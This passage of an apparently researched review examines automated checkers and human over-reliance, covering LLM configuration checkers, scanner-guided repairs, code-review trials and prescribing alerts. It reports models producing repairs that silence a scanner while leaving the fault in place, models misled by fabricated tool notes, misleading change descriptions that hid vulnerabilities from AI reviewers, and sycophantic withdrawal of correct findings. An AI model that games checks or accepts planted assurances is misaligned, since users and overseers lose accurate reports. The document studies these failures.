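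Misleading documentation can also cause a checker to misread a setting. When Lian and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 without Ciri, it flagged an error rate of 0.01 as invalid. The setting's description suggested a percentage from 0 to 100, but the program expected a fraction from 0 to 1. A careful user who compared the finding with the description would have agreed with the false alarm.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) also reports misses, in tests on GitHub scripts that set up servers and networks. Models told only to look for security risks missed more than half of the "security smells" (patterns that often indicate a weakness).

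### Rules that do not fit the context

Whether a departure from best practice matters can depend on where it occurs. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) studied settings for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs ("containers") across many machines. They note that scanners give each rule a fixed severity, although an excessive permission that does little harm in a confined area could be catastrophic in a role that covers the whole system. In 10,000 Kubernetes files, three scanners reported 14,375 distinct problems, 60% of them low severity and only 1.5% high severity. An administrator can therefore learn very little about the few problems that matter most from an error rate averaged over all findings.

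Many tests can't detect when a rule doesn't fit a configuration, because they use scanners to decide what counts as a fault. Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, trained models to detect Kubernetes faults, and labelled a file as faulty in their main dataset if at least one of three scanners flagged it. A high score on such data means the model's results match the scanners' results, including their false alarms. The emergency break-glass account would count as a fault, and a model that classified it as legitimate would score lower. *Compared to What?* (2026) raises a related objection to studies that count scanner findings in AI-written infrastructure files. Without human-written files scanned in the same way, a high count could mean either that the models write faulty files or that the rules flag almost anything.

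### What a successful repair leaves untested

Using scanners as judges is a bigger problem for repairs, because a user may apply a proposed change with one click. *LLMSecConfig* (Ye, Le and Babar, 2025) tested automatic repair on 1,000 Kubernetes configurations. Checkov, a scanner with over a thousand rules, finds a fault, and a language model writes a corrected file using the finding, the documentation and the rule's source code. Checkov then scans the corrected file, and the cycle repeats until the scan is clean or the attempts run out. Mistral Large 2 repaired 94.3% of the configurations, and GPT-4o-mini repaired 40.2%.

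The same scanner finds the fault and approves the repair, and the model receives the code of the test it has to pass. One of the paper's examples shows how a repair could pass the test without removing the fault. A setting called "allowPrivilegeEscalation" should be false, so that a program can't gain extra powers. The rule's code checks only that the setting is false, but Ye and colleagues explain that another permission, if present, overrides it and turns it back to true. A repair could satisfy this rule and still leave the program able to gain those powers, unless another rule caught that permission.

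The same difficulty arises in operating-system repairs. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) used language models to bring Linux machines into line with US military security guides. In each test, a single model proposed the commands, reviewed its own plan once for quality and once for safety, and ran the commands only if the plan passed both reviews. The system fixed up to 73% of the findings, meaning that a new scan no longer reported them. Neither review covered what software each machine was meant to run, which Hamara and colleagues leave for future work. A change could therefore pass the scan but break the service the machine is there to provide.

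Ghorab and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring a repaired file to satisfy the official Kubernetes format and produce no findings from three scanners. GPT-5.4 met this standard 98.60% of the time in the best set-up, but the researchers acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee a repaired configuration will run safely or still behave as intended.

In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) looked for faults that remain after a clean scan by testing repairs to files in Terraform, a language for describing cloud infrastructure. Of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% removed the targeted finding, but only 39.6% led to a valid plan, Terraform's preview of what it would change. Some of the failures came from the test environment. People could compare the plans before and after for only 14 repairs to real-world files, and 10 of those repairs left the original fault in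 place. A typical one rearranged a permission policy so that the scanner no longer flagged it, although the policy still granted access to every resource. The other studies would have counted these repairs as successes if the rest of the file had scanned clean. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did similarly badly, but 14 cases is a small sample and all three models are old.

A newer model can also repair the wrong thing. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) describes a test in which a scanner reported an unencrypted disk and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by removing the server's public internet address. That looks like a security improvement, so a user might well accept it. A second scan showed that the disk was still unencrypted, and the model fixed the problem when given this result. Across 70 files and three models, 32–50% of single attempts removed the finding without causing new ones. With up to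 two more attempts guided by the scanner, the figure was 68–92%. Rescanning is worth doing, but it would not have caught the permission policy.

All these repair studies start from the scanner's findings, and all except the one by Alsaid and colleagues judge a repair by whether the findings disappear. By that measure, a repair that responds to a false alarm by making a sound setting worse scores the same as one that removes a fault. A repair rate of 98.60% therefore doesn't measure how many errors of commission were made.

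### When a language model reads a scanner's report

Some systems give a scanner's results to a language model as evidence. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how independently models judge code when given such evidence. They took pairs of program functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the vulnerability patched, and asked models whether each was safe. The models also received notes from a code-analysis program, some of which were fabricated. The fabricated notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that a check added by the patch was missing. A reader could refute either by reading the function.

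False assurances did more damage. One DeepSeek model detected 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms improved its results, and the share of patched functions it correctly cleared rose from 67% to 79%. Judging by its answers, the model responded to an alarm by examining the line in question, where it found the check, but it often repeated an assurance as established fact.

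Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a false alarm can't do much to a model that already flags nearly everything. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

*asymmetry* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses patched ones. In seven models that the researchers had not used to develop the measure, the first bracket averaged +0.11 and the second averaged −0.06. The mean asymmetry in these models was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

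The models could often have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked the DeepSeek model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. Telling a model in the original prompt to treat assurances as unverified seemed to help at first, but on new functions the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note did not help either. Adding a separate verification step and using its results in the final judgement raised the DeepSeek model's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained only half as much, and its gain was not statistically significant.

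The experiment used invented notes about isolated functions, so applying its results to configuration settings is an inference. For example, a scanner might pass an MFA policy because it doesn't assess the office exception. A language model that then reads "MFA required for all users: pass" may repeat the scanner's error and fluently explain why the policy is sound. An administrator would see two checkers agree, although only the scanner had examined the policy.

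### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Lian and colleagues manually reviewed 740 of the reasons Ciri gave for its findings. They judged 93.9% clear and correct, and the rest misleading. For example, a file-permission setting of 888 is invalid because each digit must be from 0 to 7, but the reason given in one answer was that 888 was too large to be an integer.

This is a good result, but the sample included only faults that Ciri had detected correctly. Ciri's reasons can help users reject false alarms only if they look worse when the alarm is false, and the review didn't include any false alarms.

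A checker may also give a correct reason that did not produce its verdict. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer. Ciri chooses its explanation after the vote, from the most common group of reasons, so the user sees what the model usually writes to support that verdict. Its verdicts also varied with how widely discussed a setting was, which its explanations are unlikely to mention. Liu and Gao cite earlier research which found that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, and that even correct verdicts about vulnerabilities often come with fabricated or unverifiable reasoning.

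With fixed rules, by contrast, the explanation can be faithful even when the finding is wrong. ASTI's explanations are faithful by design because each belongs to the rule that fired, but the faulty fibrate rule would have given a wrong finding with a faithful explanation. For someone judging a single finding, a correct reason that they can check is more useful than a faithful one, as in the maze example. Faithfulness matters more for predicting the next mistake. If a checker's findings actually depend on a familiar name but its explanations always cite the value, a user could verify the value many times without learning when the checker is likely to fail.

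To test faithfulness, a researcher can change one feature of the input and see whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature. Liu and Gao's experiment is a partial test of this kind. It shows that the notes altered verdicts, and some answers openly cited the notes as confirmation, which at least gave the reader something to check.

### Softening criticism for the author

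A checker that uses a language model might also report fewer faults in a user's own work, because language models tend to agree with their users, which is known as *sycophancy*. Research cited by Liu and Gao found that models often abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it, even with an invalid argument. If a checker works through chat, it may withdraw a correct finding when the user objects, and the user's under-reliance would then look like agreement between the two.

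The most direct test would be to submit the same configuration twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the findings. The closest evidence Liu and Gao describe is from code review. Shahriar and colleagues added details such as the author's identity or an earlier verdict to the code, and found that all eight models they tested were susceptible to them. These details affected how readily the models flagged code more than how well they told good code from bad. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions of proposed changes and, after some refinement, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. But in a test of 100 samples, Thornton found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

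Some of these were deliberate attacks rather than flattery, as was the manipulation of the NeurIPS checklist assistant. But ordinary authors also describe their work favourably, and if that makes a checker more lenient, it can miss faults.

### What newer models change

Ghorab and colleagues' repair test allows a comparison between an old model and a much newer one. The figures are the shares of faults repaired by their standard:

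| What the model had to work with | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty file alone | 14.40% | 44.38% |
| Plus the type of fault | 87.60% | 89.90% |
| Plus a description of the fault | 89.06% | 90.62% |
| Plus a program that enforces the official format | 97.53% | 98.60% |

Given only the file, the newer model repaired three times as many faults as the older one. The difference almost disappeared once the prompt named the fault. Giving the model a precise finding and tidying its output with a fixed-rule program improved repairs more than several years of progress in models did, at least when scanners judged the results. Because the scores are so close to 100%, the test can show little further improvement.

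Stronger models have come out since these tests, so a checker built today would probably misread fewer settings and repair more of them at the first attempt. It is less certain that newer models are better at resisting false assurances. Kimi K3, one of the newer models in Liu and Gao's study, detected 19 percentage points fewer vulnerabilities when given false assurances. The older Kimi K2.6 was unaffected, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Liu and Gao ran both with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the models might do better with it on.

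Newer systems can also gather facts themselves. The models in SHIELDS could run commands and read files on the machine they were repairing, and Hamara and colleagues suspect that how well a model used these tools mattered more than its size. A checker with such access could find out when someone last used an account without MFA, though not necessarily why the account exists.

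## Controlled trials of people working with a checker

To learn directly what people do with a checker's findings, researchers have given a checker to some administrators, medical staff, programmers and students and withheld it from others. These experiments provide evidence about checkers themselves rather than AI recommendations in general, but in most of them the participants were looking at somebody else's work rather than their own.

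### Microsoft's trial with identity administrators

Bono and colleagues tested the Microsoft agent that proposes changes to Conditional Access policies. They recruited 162 freelancers with identity management experience, most of whom reported more than three years, and gave them read access to a simulated small organisation in Entra. A randomly chosen group of 79 could also see the agent's suggestions. Everyone could search the web and use other AI tools, so the comparison measures what the agent added to those.

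| Task | Scoring | Mean score without the agent | Mean score with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick two similar policies to merge | Half a point for each right policy | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Say which recommended policies are missing | F1 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the rollout of a new policy in stages | A language model applied a marking scheme | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 1 for the right policy and at least half of the right users, otherwise 0 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
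| Total | | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The administrators with the agent also took 35% less time, averaging 40 minutes compared with 62 for those without it. Bono and colleagues put the reduction at 43% because they estimate how long the unaided administrators would have needed to match the others' accuracy.

The largest relative gain was in finding missing policies, the task most like ordinary checking. Its score is F1, the measure used in the tests of Ciri, which can be calculated from the two kinds of mistake:

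F1 = 2 × *right* / (2 × *right* + *false alarms* + *misses*)

Here *right* is the number of missing policies that the administrator named, *false alarms* are policies named as missing that were in place, and *misses* are missing policies that the administrator overlooked. Somebody who named three missing policies and made seven mistakes would score 6/13, or 0.46, whether the mistakes were all false alarms or all misses. The rise from 0.15 to 0.46 is a real improvement, but it can't show whether the administrators who had the agent made mistakes by accepting its wrong suggestions or by assuming that nothing was missing when it raised no problem.

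The scoring for new users reveals even less. As Bono and colleagues describe it, an administrator who applied the policy to the right users but also to the emergency break-glass account would still have scored 1.

The reported results don't include the agent's score by itself, which would help interpret the administrators' average of 0.46. If the agent's list of missing policies was nearly perfect, administrators with that average were rejecting or overlooking a lot of good advice. If the agent would also have scored 0.46, they may simply have copied its list.

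The payment scheme may have discouraged checking too. Bono and colleagues ranked participants by multiplying their percentile for speed by their percentile for accuracy, so people could make up for careless answers by being quick. The top tenth received $85, and those outside the top 30% received $35. The researchers suggest that the agent let administrators spend less effort searching and more validating, but on the missing-policies task the group with the agent spent 3.3 minutes in total, against 4.5 for the other group, which left little time for validation.

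Microsoft tested its own product, and all three authors work there. They acknowledge that they did not measure over-reliance. No group received the suggestions without the explanations, so the trial shows only that the agent as a whole helped, at least in a simulation where nobody faced the consequences of the resulting policies.

### Critics of people's own decisions

Participants in Microsoft's trial inspected policies they had not written, whereas a much older system, a critic for antibody identification, commented on people's own reasoning. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to work out which antibodies in the patient's blood could react with donated blood. The critic monitored this analysis for errors and gave feedback while the technologist was still working. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists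 who solved four such cases with the critic's help to technologists who had no decision support.

The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often across the four cases (*p* < 0.000005). In a fuller 1999 account, the same team reported that the critic had eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four.

The remaining case was partly beyond the program's competence. Technologists with the critic tended to do better on it than those without, though the 1995 paper reports this only as a trend, so it may have been chance. Even the absence of harm is notable, because people often fail to recover when a partly automated system reasons badly. Guerlain and colleagues argue that their users could judge the computer's comments because they were doing the task themselves. That is the main argument for critiquing, and this case is some of the best trial evidence for it. But it is only one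 case, and the program may also have given good advice on the parts it did cover. The technologists could then have done better without catching any of its mistakes.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study that supports the argument more directly. The study is older than the trial, although the journal's online version dates from 2020. Thirty-two certified technologists each used one of two versions of a program. One completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised analyses that the technologists had done themselves. The first version led to 29% more errors than the second. This is a fair test of whether the person or the program should go first, but it doesn't test explanations, since the two versions differed in many other ways.

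AI Consult applies the same idea to ordinary clinic visits. It uses a language model to check clinicians' documentation and decisions, and comments only when it detects a possible error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025) compares clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians rated visits for errors. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

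The study is unusually relevant because it involved real patients and the clinicians' own decisions, although OpenAI, where Arora and Singhal work, was a partner in it. Its results are net figures, like the count of faults left in the example of the twenty settings. For every 100 diagnostic errors made without the tool, it could have prevented 16 and caused none, or prevented 20 and caused 4. Arora and Singhal say that the results depended on active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. Such encouragement could lead clinicians to accept more wrong findings as well as more right ones.

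### Code review with a model's comments to start from

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied what people do with a checker's output. They planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs, which produced 72 usable reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers wrote a review from scratch. In the second, they started from a review by GPT-4, now a very old model, and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that named every planted fault. The researchers wrote that review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic.

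| | From scratch | From GPT-4's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review supplied (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in GPT-4's reviews. (This is presumably an average of each review's percentage, since 7.1 out of 8.8 is only 81%.) This isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the researchers planted no wrong comments, so keeping nearly all of them may have been right. Many of the comments were trivial. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted faults an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's extra issues an average of 1.6.

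The misses are more revealing. GPT-4's reviews named 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%. Developers who started from nothing also found 50%. If the first group had searched as well as the second, and if the faults that GPT-4 missed were no harder for people than the rest, the person and the model together should have found about

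1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%

This is only a rough estimate, since it mixes a mean with a median and some faults are probably hard for everybody. Still, 50% is well below the estimate. GPT-4 also missed some faults that were not subtle. For example, one program was supposed to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8.

The developers' comments suggest that those who started from GPT-4's review searched less of the code themselves. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines of code in total, while those that began with GPT-4's covered 371, and developers who had received the same review tended to comment on the same places. They still found other issues, adding between four and five on average that were not in the supplied review, but few of these were planted faults.

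In the regression, GPT-4's review had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero on the odds of finding a planted fault, but the trial was too small to rule out a fair amount of help or harm. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from half the odds to twice the odds.

The developers also saved no time, even with the complete review, in which every comment was correct. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues think this was because people had to read each comment and check it against the code. If so, the developers were verifying the findings and neglecting the surrounding code, which would prevent errors of commission better than errors of omission.

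All of them were reviewing other people's programs, so the trial can't show how authors would respond to comments on their own code.

### When alerts are wrong and dangers go unreported

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree each prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines to enter included one that was unsafe for that patient, sometimes seriously and in one case potentially lethally. In three cases there was no checker. In three others, an alert appeared when the student entered the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three, the researchers set the checker to miss the unsafe medicine and flag a safe one.

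The conditions favoured careful checking. Each alert gave a general warning, then specific details, and linked to a standard drug reference, which the students could open at any time. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

Sorting the results by what the checker did about each medicine gives the following picture:

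| | Unsafe medicine withheld or corrected | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Checker raised an alert about it | 91.7% | 64.3% |
| Checker raised no alert about it | 22.2% | 5.3% |

Students accepted 92% of the checker's correct findings and 64% of its wrong ones (middle row). They prescribed 78% of the unsafe medicines that the checker failed to report, compared with 49% when they had no checker (bottom row).

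The difference between the two columns also shows how well students could tell unsafe medicines from safe ones. Without a checker, it was 43.5 percentage points. With one, it was 27.4 points among medicines with an alert and 16.9 among those without. Some of this drop could be because some percentages were already near 0 or 100. But *d′*, which converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve and measures the distance between the two, falls in the same way, from about 1.5 to 1.0 and 0.9. The students could tell the medicines apart reasonably well by themselves, but used less of that ability when the checker gave them a verdict or appeared to.

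The checker was still very useful when it was right. Counting both kinds of error equally, students made 0.56 errors per case without it, 0.14 when it worked and 1.42 when it failed. If *p* is the share of cases in which it fails, having the checker is better as long as

0.14 + (1.42 − 0.14) × *p* < 0.56

which holds when *p* is below about a third. In the experiment *p* was a half, so the students made more errors with the checker than without it. A real checker might fail much less often, but these acceptance rates wouldn't necessarily stay the same. Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more accurate automation made people more likely to rely on it when it failed.

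The figure for silence may overstate the effect of silence alone, because whenever the checker missed an unsafe medicine, it also raised a false alarm about a safe one. Every case contained exactly one unsafe medicine, so a student who had noticed this and believed the false alarm had good reason to stop looking. A condition with a miss and no false alarm would have separated the two effects.

Students could also give a reason when they overrode an alert, and their reasons fit the theory that explanations help when people can check them. Students who overrode a false alarm commonly wrote that the drug reference listed no such problem, while those who overrode a correct alert tended to mention the illness being treated or that the patient usually took the medicine. Neither reason addresses a warning that the medicine is unsafe. Checking the reference seems to have worked for the students who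 did it, but nearly two-thirds of the false alarms still misled students, even though the reference was one click away.

Neither an interruption nor a longer case history with more medicines made any clear difference to over-reliance. The longer cases didn't raise the error rate much even without a checker, so they may not have been much harder. The students had little experience of prescribing, and few had any training in electronic systems. They also hadn't chosen the medicines themselves, which removes one of the supposed advantages of critiquing.

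### Spelling, grammar and skilled writers

An experiment on spelling and grammar checking by Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and colleagues (2005) suggests that skill offers little protection against such results. In the experiment, 65 university students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the language checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five real errors that Word marked, five real errors that it didn't mark, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it marked as wrong. The researchers split the students into a stronger and a weaker half by their university admissions test scores.

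On the errors that Word marked, everyone did better with the checker, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones.

The checker's false alarms led both the stronger and the weaker half of the students to spoil more correct passages than they did without it. The two halves were equally likely to do this, though the researchers had expected false alarms to mislead only the weaker students.

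The stronger students' performance on errors that Word missed fell the most when the checker was on. They were much better than the weaker half at finding these errors without the checker, but with it they left about twice as many in place and did no better than the weaker half.

The San Mateo Daily Journal reported overall totals for the study's 33 undergraduates. Those with higher verbal scores made an average of 5 errors without the checker and 16 with it, and those with lower scores made 12.3 and 17. The letter had only 15 planted items, so these totals must come from a different way of counting, but they too show more errors with the checker.

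According to Silverman and Wenig, a critic can remind experts of knowledge they have overlooked. The stronger students knew how to spell "roll-out", because those without a checker corrected mistakes of that kind. But in this experiment, the checker seems to have made students overlook what they knew when it didn't flag a mistake, perhaps because they looked at the underlined words and didn't proofread the rest.

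The experiment used Word 2003. Word's grammar checker has changed a great deal since then, and a language model would easily catch "role-out". These improvements reduce the number of errors a checker misses more than they change how people respond to the missed errors.

### Acting on wrong findings and overlooking missed faults

The main trials differ a good deal in how much they reveal about each kind of error:

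| Trial | Errors of commission | Errors of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues, sign-in policies | Not separable from other mistakes | Not separable from other mistakes |
| Guerlain and colleagues, antibodies | One case partly beyond the critic, with a trend towards fewer misdiagnoses | The same case, with no separate count |
| Tufano and colleagues, code | No wrong comments planted | Few planted faults found beyond those in GPT-4's review |
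| Lyell and colleagues, prescriptions | 64% with a false alarm, 7% with no checker | 78% with a miss, 49% with no checker |
| Galletta and colleagues, a letter | More than with no checker, whatever the student's ability | About twice as many among stronger students |

Only the experiments on prescribing and on the letter measured both errors of omission and errors of commission, and both rose in each experiment. Which is the greater problem depends on whether one is concerned with total harm, as a hospital might be, or with whether the checker is to blame. In the prescribing experiment, students with a failing checker made more errors of omission (78%) than of commission (64%), so omission was the larger source of total errors. But students without a checker already overlooked half of the unsafe medicines, so the checker's failure added 29 percentage points to the errors of omission and 57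 to the errors of commission.

The antibody trial is the exception, because its checker had incomplete knowledge but did no apparent harm. Its users were doing their own analysis, unlike the students with their lists of medicines and the developers with other people's programs. They were also certified professionals, and the critic commented on each step of their reasoning while they worked. Any of these differences could explain the result. Finding out which would require an experiment that changed one at a time, for instance by having half of the administrators in a trial write the policies and the other half inherit them.

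Errors of omission still matter because current checkers miss things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and submitted them to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Nobody in that test had to act on the results, but an author who took the best system's report as complete would have left 29 errors in the papers. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A person might also overlook these, since there is no suspicious sentence to notice and finding them requires knowing what the paper should contain.

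Litvak did not measure false alarms. Pooling several systems would normally produce more of them, so an author who used all the tools to avoid errors of omission might make more errors of commission.

### Separating the explanation from the rest of the checker

Trials that compare people working with and without a checker provide the unaided group needed to measure errors of omission, but they can't isolate the effect of an explanation. A checker provides a pointer to a particular place, a verdict that something there is wrong, often a proposed change, and some kind of reason. The difference between the two groups is the combined effect of all of these.

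Students withheld 7% of safe medicines without a checker and 64% when a false alarm gave details and a link. Because no students saw a bare alert, the experiment can't show whether the details and link prevented some of these errors or persuaded more students to make them. They would have prevented errors if a bare alert had led students to withhold 80%, for example, but added errors if it had led them to withhold 50%.

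Word gave its users little more than a coloured underline and a suggested wording, while the prescribing system gave details and a reference. Comparing the two trials can't show what effect this difference had, because the participants, the tasks and the difficulty of the errors also differed. But people followed Word's false alarms with hardly any explanation, so over-reliance doesn't require a persuasive one. The medical students had specific details, a reliable source to check them against and an instruction to use it, and these together were not enough to prevent over-reliance.

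In another of Microsoft's trials, security analysts sorted emails that users had reported as suspicious, some of them with an agent that gave a verdict and an explanation for each email. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports that verdicts were 77% more accurate with the agent and that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The explanations contributed significantly to the gain in efficiency, and analysts did not tend to accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious without checking them.

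This is encouraging but indirect evidence about checkers, because the agent judged emails, not the analysts' own work. Greater efficiency also doesn't prove that the explanations made checking easier. The rubber-stamping result concerns emails that the agent called malicious, but a checker's miss is more like a malicious email that the agent called harmless. Analysts with the agent spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which is sensible if the agent sorted the emails correctly but risky otherwise.

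Researchers who study code review were still asking for better experiments in 2026. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes a "distinct lack of research" on making AI-generated reviews more transparent. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed people about code changes written largely by AI, calls for controlled studies of automation bias among reviewers and for research into which kinds of evidence, including records of the reasons for a change, improve their reviews. To test whether explanations help people review a checker's findings, researchers would have to give all participants the same findings, including some false alarms, and remove the explanations for half of them.

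## Experiments that add or remove an explanation

Researchers have often given all participants the same advice but explained it to only some of them. The advice was an AI recommendation rather than a checker's finding. Participants judged reviews, mazes, quiz answers and used-car prices, none of which were their own work, so anything the results imply about people's own configurations is an inference.

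### Highlighted words and highlighted paths

Early experiments often seemed to show that explanations help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

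Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the answer, and for logic questions it was an argument of a sentence or two.

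On the beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% with the confidence level alone and 88% with highlights as well. The averages were similar because highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The only possible answers were "positive" and "negative", so people with highlights must have accepted more of the AI's advice in both cases. The logic questions showed the same pattern.

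On the book reviews, highlights instead made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants became wary of the AI after seeing a few obvious mistakes.

Poor explanations don't seem to be the reason for the main result, because accuracy did not change significantly when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Participants also had some reason to be careful. Those who judged reviews earned a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not do by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time.

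The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues had a different outcome. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, 170 people saw only the AI's answer and another 170 also saw a highlighted path to the exit. The path made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes (10 by 10 squares). In medium mazes (25 by 25), the estimated effect was a reduction in over-reliance, but it was too uncertain to be conclusive. In hard mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted clearly fewer of the AI's wrong answers. They also chose the right exit more often overall, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all the AI's answers.

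Over-reliance depended heavily on how the explanation was presented. When the researchers wrote the same path out in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied as much as they did with no explanation. The 15 people who saw the highlighted path turn blue after crossing a wall accepted no wrong answers. In another experiment, over-reliance fell when the researchers raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents.

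These results are compatible with Bansal's, partly because a highlighted path through a big maze is much easier to check than a highlighted phrase in a review. The other reason is what people saw when the advice was wrong. A feature of an explanation can help someone judge advice only if it is more common, or less common, with wrong advice than with right advice. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If *q* is again the chance that the advice is wrong, then

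odds that the advice is wrong, given the feature = *q* / (1 − *q*) × *r*

*r* = *P*(feature | wrong advice) / *P*(feature | right advice)

In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, and no right answer did, so anyone who noticed such a path could be certain the answer was wrong. For the logic questions, by contrast, the researchers wrote an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and at the same brief length as those for right answers, so *r* was about 1 for tone and length. Participants could find a difference only by working through the logic, which was the task itself.

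A feature with *r* = 1 can still change what people do, in which case it is persuasive but not informative. The mazes are close to a best case for explanations because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, such as a path through a wall. A false alarm from a real checker may quote a real rule and describe the setting accurately, with no comparable mistake for the user to notice.

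### Sources, contradictions and evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* tested explanations and links separately. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The chatbot gave each answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
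|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw a bare answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more useful than the rates themselves. An explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong ones by nearly 5. Links helped in both cases, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%, close to the rate with a bare answer.

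Whether that last change is worth making depends on how often the advice is right. If *a* is the share of right answers and these acceptance rates hold, links alone lead to more correct decisions when

(79.9 − 73.4) × *a* < (76.9 − 68.2) × (1 − *a*)

that is, when *a* is below about 57%. A good checker is right more often than that. A study that counted only correct decisions would therefore recommend adding the explanation, although people would then accept more of the false alarms.

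Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, but those who opened one still accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% among those who had links and ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused the difference.

Three of the chatbot's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

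Contradictions appeared in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right answers, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. The other nine explanations for wrong answers were consistent, which makes *r* 0.75. With half of all answers wrong, a reader who finds no contradiction should lower their estimate of the chance of an error only from 50% to 43%. Checking a finding's explanation for contradictions will therefore catch some false alarms, but a consistent explanation is weak evidence that the finding is correct.

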